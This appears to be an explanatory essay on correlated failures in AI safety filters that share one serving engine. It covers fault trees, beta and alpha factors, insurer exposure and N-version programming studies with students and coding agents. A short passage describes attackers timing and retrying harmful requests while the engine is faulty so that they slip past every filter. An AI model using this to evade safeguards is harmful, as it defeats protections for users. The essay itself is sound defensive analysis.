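An auditor can't tell from a difference alone whether it comes from a bug, a quantized copy, a hidden instruction that the provider adds to each prompt, or a substitute model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on two sets of questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a faithful service, since the test covers only the questions that the auditor chose. The study also used a threshold at which one honest service in twenty would fail by chance.

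To look for shared faults, an auditor would have to compare the providers with one another as well as with a correct copy. If two providers differ from the correct copy but not from each other, they may have the same engine bug. They may also have chosen the same quantized weights to save money, which would be a shared cause of worse answers but not a software fault. The quickest way to find out would be to ask both providers which engine and weights they use, if they were willing to answer.

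Ordinary variation in a service's answers makes such comparisons harder. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) sent the same 100 ranking questions to four providers, each with a different model, at five times on each of two days. The target, set in advance, was a within-day reliability of 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement. No provider reached it, and the best scored 0.879. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell short even though it reported the same dated version in every reply, so an unchanged version label does not guarantee repeatable answers. An auditor who tested one provider in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake this variation for a difference between them. Testing both at the same times, and comparing each provider's answers with its own earlier ones, would show how large a gap must be to indicate a real difference.

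## How should a fault tree represent shared software?

A fault tree should give shared software its own event wherever the analyst knows what the components share and can estimate how often it fails. For shared causes that nobody has identified, the analyst can add a single parameter to cover them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their reliability textbook slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call the first method explicit modeling and the second implicit modeling. Many engineers call the second method parametric.

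### The engine as an event of its own

In the chatbot whose input filter, chat model and output filter all run on one serving engine, suppose each of these three safeguards misses 5 percent of harmful requests when the engine works properly and 50 percent when it has a silent fault. The engine is faulty 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that in either condition, a miss by one safeguard doesn't make the others more likely to miss. These numbers are invented.

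| Engine | Share of time | Chance that one safeguard misses | Chance that all three miss | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 99% | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.00012 |
| Faulty | 1% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| Long-run average | | 0.0545 | 0.00137 | 0.00137 |

A harmful request gets past all three safeguards about 1.4 times in a thousand, and 91 percent of these failures happen during the 1 percent of the time when the engine is faulty.

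An analyst who tested each safeguard separately over a long period would measure a miss rate of 0.0545 for each. Multiplying the three rates, as if the misses were independent, gives 0.00016, about 8.5 times too low. The correct product has larger second and third factors, which take the earlier misses into account:

0.0545 × 0.091 × 0.276 ≈ 0.00137

The factors rise because each miss is evidence that the engine is faulty. The chance that it is faulty is 1 percent before any miss, 9 percent after the first safeguard misses, and 50 percent after the second misses, so the third is much more likely to miss.

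The fault tree's top event sits above an OR gate with two branches, "engine working and all three miss" and "engine faulty and all three miss". A simpler tree would treat an engine fault as enough by itself to cause the top event, like unit A in NASA's example. That works for a crash that stops both filters, if the filters fail open and the chat model runs elsewhere and has no training to refuse. It overstates the effect of a silent fault that only makes each safeguard worse. The dependence in that case is probabilistic rather than logical. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for uses such as spotting people on railway tracks, illustrates this kind of dependence with storms and lightning, which often occur together although each can occur without the other. The paper notes that risk models often leave it out.

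An explicit event also helps an operator decide what to repair. If engineers halved the normal miss rate of all three safeguards, the total would fall by only 8 percent, to 0.00127. Halving the time the engine is faulty would cut it by 45 percent, to 0.00075. The same tree can also give the risk on a particular day. Once staff discover that the engine is faulty, the chance of a triple miss is 0.125, or 91 times the long-run average, until they repair it. That may justify taking the service offline.

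The method works only for causes that the analyst thinks of. Few people drawing a fault tree for LiteLLM in early 2026 would have included the security scanner through which attackers stole its passwords.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, written β, is the share of a component's failures that strike all its redundant partners at the same time. If Q is the chance that one component fails, then βQ is the part it shares with its partners and (1 − β)Q is the part that is its own. For three components:

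P(all three fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q at 0.0545, a β of about 0.022 gives the correct total of 0.00137. So if only one miss in 45 comes from a cause that defeats all three safeguards, the risk is 8.5 times what simple multiplication gives. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, similarly argues that when two protective barriers each rarely fail by themselves, even a small shared cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

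The beta factor is popular partly because it needs only one number. A literature review co-written by Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, calls it the de facto model because IEC 61508, an international safety standard for all industries, considers it. The review adds that engineers must work out for themselves how to apply it in their industry.

Relying on one number has a cost, because a β that fits three safeguards is wrong for two or four:

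| Safeguards on the engine | Chance that all miss, from the explicit tree | Chance from β = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure disables every safeguard completely, so a fourth safeguard appears to reduce the risk by only a tenth. In the explicit fault tree, it cuts the risk by more than half, because a safeguard on a faulty engine still catches half of the harmful requests. An operator who relied on the beta-factor model might wrongly decide that the fourth safeguard was not worth adding.

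β also depends on what the fault does. If a faulty engine made all three safeguards miss every time instead of half the time, the β that reproduced the total would be about 0.17, nearly eight times as high, even though the engine was faulty no more often. An operator therefore can't safely borrow another company's β without knowing which faults produced it.

### Alpha factors and shocks

Nuclear engineers have developed models that distinguish partial from total failures. The alpha-factor model replaces β with several numbers. For three components, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of recorded faults that disabled exactly one, exactly two or all three. Suppose an operator's log lists 100 faults, of which 95 disabled one safeguard, 3 disabled two and 2 disabled all three. The alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the chance that a single cause disables all three is:

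3α₃ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃) × Q ≈ 0.056 × Q

The formula counts disabled safeguards instead of faults. The log contains 107 of them (95 + 6 + 6), and 6 come from faults that disabled all three safeguards. Treating every shared fault as if it had disabled all three would give a share of 12/107, which is twice as high.

Records of past failures often don't show how many components a fault would have disabled in a different system. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a two-volume guide from 1988, introduced the impact vector to handle this uncertainty. It lists the probabilities that a past event would have disabled none, one, two or more of the components in the system under study. For example, Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug gave wrong results only for some batch sizes and model configurations. An analyst with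 three safeguards on the same chips might judge that the bug would have disabled none of them with probability 0.7, one with 0.15, two with 0.1 and all three with 0.05. Writing these judgments down lets other people dispute them.

Shock models describe the shared cause itself. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at random, and each shock disables each component with probability p, as if by a separate toss of a weighted coin. A fuller version adds lethal shocks, which disable everything. If μ is the chance that an ordinary shock is under way and ω the chance of a lethal one, shared causes disable all three components with probability of about:

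μ × p³ + ω

The worked example is a shock model with μ = 0.01, p = 0.5 and ω = 0, which gives the 0.00125 in the table's second row. A fourth safeguard multiplies the first term by another p, which helps against silent faults, but it leaves ω unchanged, so it doesn't help against a fault that defeats every safeguard at once.

To use any of these models, analysts must decide which components to group together. Nuclear analysts call such a set a common-cause component group, and its members usually share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Software components might instead share an engine version, update schedule and settings file. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 2025 that uncertainty in its own methods could lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. It said the guidance needed revision on how to choose the groups and how to treat failures that affect more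 than one reactor unit.

An AI provider's customers face a similar choice about whether two platforms count as one group. Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic's own service were nearly separate for the routing bug of 2025, but they would count as one group for a fault in Claude's weights. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method that deals with this by including the causes of failures in the calculation. An analyst could then use one set of alphas for routing faults and another for training faults.

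A fault tree can combine explicit events and parameters, as long as no cause is counted twice. An analyst who draws the engine as its own event should remove engine faults from the records used to estimate β, so that β covers only causes without their own events, such as a poisoned package that nobody listed.

### The same average with a very different worst day

The same choice affects estimates of total harm. Suppose a thousand people use a service and each has a 0.1 percent chance of harm per day.

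| | Users' failures are independent | All users fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody is harmed on a given day | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more are harmed on a given day | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

In the second case, a day with ten or more victims is nearly ten thousand times as likely, and every such day has a thousand victims. Even if only a tenth of each person's risk comes from a shared cause, the chance of ten or more victims is about one in ten thousand, almost a thousand times what it would be if the risks were independent.

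Past experience can be misleading. If failures are independent, the operator sees a victim on most days and knows it has a problem. If failures are fully shared, there is a 48 percent chance of two years without a victim, and a customer who chose suppliers by their record might well prefer the supplier with shared failures.

A regulator who cares about the worst day therefore needs another limit in addition to the one on the average, such as a maximum probability of more than ten victims in a single day. This would also give developers a reason to estimate dependence, which they need to calculate that probability.

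### Where the numbers for software would come from

Records of shared software failures are scarce, and it takes a long time to show that an engine rarely fails. A hundred days without a fault are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an engine that is faulty on as many as 3 percent of days. To show that faults occur on fewer than one day in a thousand, an operator would need about 3,000 fault-free days, or more than eight years. Few operators run one version of an engine for even one year. Silent faults make the record even less reliable, because a fault may have occurred on a day when nobody noticed one.

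Uncertainty about how often the engine is faulty has a large effect on the result. In the worked example, the probability of a triple miss is 0.00025 if the engine is faulty 0.1 percent of the time and about fifty times higher, 0.0126, if it is faulty 10 percent of the time. Public outage records seldom give causes, so an analyst can't get a β for engines from them.

Hardware experience is a poor guide to β for software. Two pumps of the same design wear at slightly different rates, so one often fails while the other still works. Two copies of a program that receive the same input will normally hit the same bug, which puts β close to 1 for that bug. The three safeguards are somewhat less likely to fail together because they process different text. For example, a bug triggered by a long reply would affect the output filter but might not affect the input filter.

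Running different software for each safeguard would lower β, but by less than if the programs failed independently, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this problem is worse where one family of AI models writes, defends and tests the software. The fault tree for such a system should also include the shared model as an event.

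Attackers can also undermine the calculation by timing their requests. The engine is faulty 1 percent of the time, but the risk depends on how many harmful requests arrive during that 1 percent. If attackers noticed the fault, perhaps from users' complaints about garbled answers, and sent half of their requests while it lasted, the average chance of a triple miss would be about 0.063 instead of 0.00137. They could retry too. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be 74 percent on a faulty engine and about 1 in 800 on a working one.

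Past rates help even less with supply-chain compromises, in which attackers create the fault. LiteLLM's users went from no such compromise to two within seven months. Here it makes more sense to first assume that an attack succeeds, work out what would happen, and report that result separately. An analyst can usually find out which safeguards would fail if the engine's next release were malicious, even with no idea how likely that is.

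### Evaluations that run on different software

A safety evaluation measures a model together with the software that runs it. If a developer tests the three safeguards on a research system whose engine never fails, each safeguard misses 5 percent of the time and all three miss together 0.0125 percent of the time. On the live service, all three miss together eleven times as often. Even if the weights and prompts are identical and the evaluation contains no mistake, its result doesn't apply to the system the public uses.

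*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a similar limit for railways. A claim that a system detects a person on the tracks 99.9999 percent of the time holds only for the expected operating environment. A language model's environment includes the kinds of request people send, as well as the engine version, chips, batch sizes, cache and server load.

Developers can make evaluation evidence easier to transfer by recording these details with each result and repeating the tests after each change. Sending a small set of prompts to both systems can also show whether they behave alike, though detecting small differences takes very large samples. Even on the live service, a short test can mislead. If an auditor sends 10,000 harmful prompts in one afternoon when the engine is working properly, they will probably see one or two triple misses, although the long-run average is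 about 14. If the engine is faulty that day, they will see more than a thousand. Spreading the same prompts over a year would give a much better estimate of that average.

The auditor should also send each prompt to all three safeguards and count how often all of them miss. Many published evaluations score a model or a filter by itself, and separate scores can't show whether the misses fall on the same prompts or at the same times. Counting joint misses avoids having to multiply the separate miss rates. People most want to multiply when joint misses are rare, but that is also when counting them takes many prompts.

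### For and against putting numbers on software failure

Some engineers object that software doesn't fail at random, because a program that gives the wrong answer to an input will give the same wrong answer tomorrow. On this view, "the engine fails 1 percent of the time" doesn't describe a property of the engine. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes further difficulties with AI. It compares assessing a modern AI system to modeling a "control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". It describes standard calculations of the time between failures as insufficient for such systems, and notes that fault trees can miss new ways to fail that the system itself creates.

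The first objection fails because, even if the program is completely predictable, the requests, batch sizes and server loads that trigger its bugs are not, and their frequency can be measured. The resulting probability depends on how the program is used. Wisakanto and colleagues' objection applies more to models than to the software beneath them. They accept that analysis by components can work for traditional software with well-defined modules, such as a serving engine, a gateway or an installer. The shared part of the tree is therefore easier to analyze than the model, which is one reason to draw it separately.

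An analyst who multiplies three miss rates without a term for dependence is assuming that β is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for three programs that run on one engine. A rough guess of 0.02 or 0.1 would be closer.

People may mistake a rough guess for a measurement. Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This is sensible, but ignoring dependence can still put an estimate in the wrong band. In the worked example, the correct figure of 0.00137 falls between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, while the multiplied figure of 0.00016 falls one band lower.

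Probabilities in a fault tree are most useful for comparing repairs and for finding out which unknown matters most. Tiny probabilities produced by multiplication are the least trustworthy, such as a claim that five safeguards fail together once in ten million requests. A reviewer can check such a claim by asking how often the engine, the gateway and the installer fail. If failures in any one of them defeat all five safeguards more often than once in ten million requests, the claim is wrong.

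Some requirements need no probability estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. A fixed rule for chatbots might require that no single software fault can disable every safeguard. An inspector could check this from a list of what each safeguard runs on, and the chatbot with one engine would fail.

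### AI risk assessments and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Public risk estimates mostly measure what a model can do, such as how well it writes attack code, and the researchers argue that these scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not estimates of harm. They recommend two tools for representing dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. For the chatbot, arrows would run from the engine to each safeguard, and the network would raise the chance of an engine fault after every miss, as in the worked example. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen amount of dependence. It suits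 failures that tend to happen together for reasons nobody has listed, but a copula fitted to ordinary days may badly understate how failures cluster on the worst day.

The paper also outlines how governments could use such models. Developers would have to model the dependence between failures, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would check them against preset limits before allowing a release. The paper offers this as one option and leaves the choice of limits to policymakers.

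Many AI developers and researchers have instead worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model because it isn't meant to list every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is. A risk model should supply evidence to the safety case. If a safety case rests on three safeguards, one step of its argument would be that they fail independently. A fault tree that includes their shared engine would show that this step is false.

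*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered filters around generative AI, builds dependence into its mathematics. Suppose that a shared fault occurs with probability of at most γ, and that without it the layers miss independently, at rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Then:

P(all three miss) ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

Nobody can use this formula to certify a total risk below γ, however good the individual filters become. If γ is above the permitted risk, the only remedy is to reduce it, so the paper argues for filters with different vendors, training data and types of input. It lists shared base models, shared infrastructure and shared definitions of harmful content as reasons why layers fail together.

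The formula assumes the worst during a fault, so it needs no estimate of what happens then. In the worked example it gives a limit of 0.0101, about seven times the true 0.00137, because the safeguards still catch some harmful requests on a faulty engine. If the permitted risk were one in 500, the chatbot would meet it, but the formula couldn't prove that. For an unfamiliar engine, the cautious limit is probably the better choice, because an operator is much more likely to know how often faults occur than exactly how they affect each filter. But γ must also be measured, so the formula doesn't remove the shortage of data.

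Dependence also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated, so the last nine add no protection. This is equivalent to a β of 1. The paper concludes that developers should proceed more cautiously if their techniques share ways of failing, and that a technique with different weaknesses is worth much more than its success rate suggests. It mainly covers weaknesses shared by the techniques themselves, but shared software could cause even techniques with nothing else in common to fail together.

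### Insurers

Insurers depend on claims being mostly independent, so they have a direct financial interest in the question. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $1 million a year whether or not the claims are linked. If the claims are independent, a $10 million reserve would almost always cover a year's claims. If all the companies use the same faulty software and claim together, the insurer owes $1 billion that year.

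Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarizes a white paper by Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The paper warns that flaws in widely used AI systems could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that existing methods can't easily model how those losses would accumulate. Co-author Ed Pocock told Global Reinsurance that insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether failures could be correlated across a portfolio. Gallagher Re says that current evaluations don't assess this. Like fault-tree analysts, insurers lack a count of joint failures, which separate scores don't provide.

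Others in the industry agree about the danger. According to Lockton, a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla discusses shared AI infrastructure as well as shared models. Brokers and AI insurers gain if companies worry about gaps in their cover. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* cites a study by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system and doesn't sell insurance. In the study, the board warns that reliance on a few AI providers creates single points of failure.

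Estimates of actual losses are rough. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. The article doesn't name the provider, but the date fits the Cloudflare failure that took ChatGPT offline. The reinsurer Munich Re cited the outage as evidence that exposure builds up when businesses rely on a few shared suppliers. The estimate presumably covers every kind of business that went offline, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a fault in AI software alone.

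Some insurers have responded by seeking to limit cover. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to the British firm GMAL, AIG has since denied this. GMAL also says that Chubb and Great American want changes similar to W. R. Berkley's because the risk is hard to identify, model and price. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb will cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. This account is secondhand, but such a clause would fit Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, which advises customers to treat AI as a multiplier of existing insured risks, not as a separate category.

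An exclusion for widespread incidents removes the claims that make the insurer's worst year so bad. Alternatively, the insurer can limit the total it will pay for one event. Gallagher Re recommends such limits, along with better models of correlated risk, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. In the example with a thousand companies, a $10 million limit would cut the insurer's expected cost for fully shared claims from $1 million a year to $10,000. The companies would bear the other $990,000 unless they could recover it from the software's supplier. Hill and Pocock note in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, the same Gallagher Re white paper, that suppliers' contracts often cap their liability, and much of the shared software is open-source and has no supplier to sue.

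*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward good risk management rather than exclude AI risks. For shared software, an insurer could ask each customer which engine, gateway and package versions it runs, then count how many customers run the same ones. The count would not require an estimate of β, and it would show the insurer how many claims one bad release could cause.

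## Does running different software make failures independent?

Running different software usually doesn't make failures independent, though it often makes them less closely linked. Programs written by different people for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a backup with different software catches fewer failures than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Engineers call this use of separately built software design diversity. Its best-studied form is N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and its cost kept it mostly within safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap.

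### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program takes simulated radar readings, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

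Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

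The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures were independent, the chance of a joint failure on any one test would follow from the programs' separate failure rates:

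P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 of the million tests, a tenth of the actual number. The standard deviation of that count would be about 11, so the actual number was about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33 standard deviations.

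Around half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer after rounding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, others tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

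Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one test in a million.

### Objections and replies

The strongest critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had co-invented N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

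Avizienis called the students' programming process "casual" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were far more reliable than those in the published UCLA experiments, including one by Kelly in which the programs failed on 27 percent of tests. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair because Kelly may have chosen difficult test cases.

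The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. The UCLA team had not published a test of independence. NASA ran a separate experiment with twenty programs from four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. The researchers again rejected independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) is the published version, and Kelly himself took part in the experiment and co-wrote the paper.

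Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two of its programs failed, even if they gave different wrong answers. In that case there may be no majority, and the system would stop instead of acting on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed. Which of them is right depends on the consequences of giving no answer. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish railways turned the signals red when their programs disagreed. For a chatbot, this is the distinction between the "no answer" and "harmful answer" fault trees.

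Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that a system with enough versions might still reach the required reliability. They warned mainly about extreme claims, such as at most one failure in a billion flight hours for critical aircraft systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at that level. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, summarize the later view that several versions can be expected to do better than one, and the disagreement among researchers about how much better.

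### Why difficult inputs link failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers working independently can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Suppose everyone who might have written the program wrote a version of it. The share of those versions that would fail on a particular input, θ, measures how hard that input is.

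A version chosen at random fails on a given input with probability θ, so its overall failure rate is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ]. If two versions come from programmers chosen independently, both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], and the definition of variance turns this into:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance measures how much θ differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Failures are therefore independent only in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

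Two classes of input are enough to show the effect. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Share of inputs | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.004 | 0.0009 |

Multiplying the average failure rates gives a probability of 0.000016 that both versions fail on the same input, which is about 57 times too low. When one version fails, the other also fails 23 percent of the time, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. Failures of the three safeguards on one engine were correlated for a similar reason, but the hidden condition in that case was a faulty engine, whereas these two programs share only the problem they solve.

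The formula describes an average over all the programmers who might have done the work. Two particular programs can fail on completely different inputs, but an operator can't count on getting such a pair.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how correlated failures affect majority voting. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. Voting can even raise the chance of failure. On an input that 60 percent of programmers get wrong, a vote among three versions fails 65 percent of the time, and a vote among five fails 68 percent.

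### Requiring different methods

In that model, every team is free to work as it likes. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that must use different methods, which researchers call forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficult inputs, θ₁ for one and θ₂ for the other, and the same steps give:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* concludes that doing better than independence is therefore possible in theory.

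Suppose two methods have the failure rates in the table, but a different 1 percent of inputs is hard for each. Each version still fails 0.4 percent of the time. Both versions fail on about 7 inputs in a million, compared with 16 if their failures were independent and 900 if they used the same method.

It is hard to know in advance which methods have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller show that different decisions during development make different behavior likely, which gives a manager some reason to insist on them. They also found the best way to divide methods among versions for certain systems that work as long as one version works. Two safety filters are such a system if a request has to pass both, since one working filter is enough to stop a harmful request. For systems in which three versions vote, they found no simple rule that avoids relying on conditions nobody can check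 in practice.

### When language models write the versions

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether programs written by language models fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 study with AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and correct code on their own. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. The table gives the results of the million-test runs in both studies.

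| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures in a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but voting reduced their failures only threefold, compared with about seventeenfold for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues regard the improvement as strong evidence that the method is useful with coding agents. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 56 percent of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the 131 that remained after voting.

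The published counts are also consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests. If so, a majority vote among three programs would fail on all 419 whenever at least two of the three were among those 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. With five programs, 27 percent of the possible groups would still fail on those tests.

The main shared mistake was in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The acceptance test offered little protection, since a program that fails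 on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models each wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. The next table shows how that percentage varied with what the five versions had in common.

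| | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most and rewording the prompt did almost nothing, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini together reached 0.97. A company with one very good model may therefore get less reliable results if it adds votes from weaker ones.

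Programs that fail on different tests may still fail for the same reason. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, and most of them came from the same shortcut of looking at a grid's overall size and ignoring how its contents were arranged. An operator who saw only the patterns might have thought the programs were diverse.

The study left out the largest models, and stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models might do better. Contest problems are small and precisely worded. Nogueira and colleagues think this makes them a favorable case for independence, since unclear requirements give programmers another way to make the same mistake.

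### Engines, chips and providers

A provider can apply design diversity by running one model on several serving engines or several kinds of chip. Some inputs may be hard for most engines, such as very long prompts, unusual batch sizes or sudden cancellations. If most engines are more likely to fail on these, the Eckhardt and Lee result applies to them as it does to missile programs. Researchers have not yet counted how often two engines fail on the same request.

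Anthropic's bugs of 2025 are the best public evidence that separate platforms help. Two of the three bugs never reached customers on other companies' platforms, and the third, a routing bug, barely did. Anthropic doesn't explain why those customers escaped. The servers on those platforms may have received different updates, even if much of the software was the same. A provider can get that kind of protection more easily by releasing one version to different groups of servers at different times, though repairs then also arrive at different times.

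Running on three kinds of chip also creates work, because each needs its own optimizations. Anthropic says any change to its infrastructure requires careful validation on every platform and configuration.

Suppose engineers introduce ten bugs a year on each platform. With one platform, they catch 90 percent, and the one bug that escapes affects every user. With three platforms, they have less time for each and catch only 80 percent, so six bugs escape, each affecting a third of users. The largest incident is a third the size, but the total harm has doubled. The extra platforms are still worthwhile for someone mainly concerned with limiting the largest incident, provided that testing doesn't get much worse.

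A second platform can also reveal silent failures. The faulty operation behind Anthropic's compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a provider could have noticed the error by sending one request in ten thousand to both kinds of machine and comparing the token probabilities. Both machines must use the same weights, and the comparison has to allow for small rounding differences. This method can't detect errors that both machines make in the same way.

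Voting suits filters better than chatbots because verdicts such as "harmful" are easier to compare than long written answers. An operator with two filters on different engines could block a request if either filter flags it. This makes an engine fault less likely to let harmful text through, but it also blocks every harmless request that either filter wrongly flags.

Buying from two providers with different models protects customers better against outages than against wrong answers. Outages at rival companies up to 2024 coincided about as often as chance predicts, whereas language models often make the same mistakes on hard problems. Agreement between a hospital's two chatbots is therefore better evidence that they are right about a common drug than about a rare combination of drugs.

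### What removes diversity

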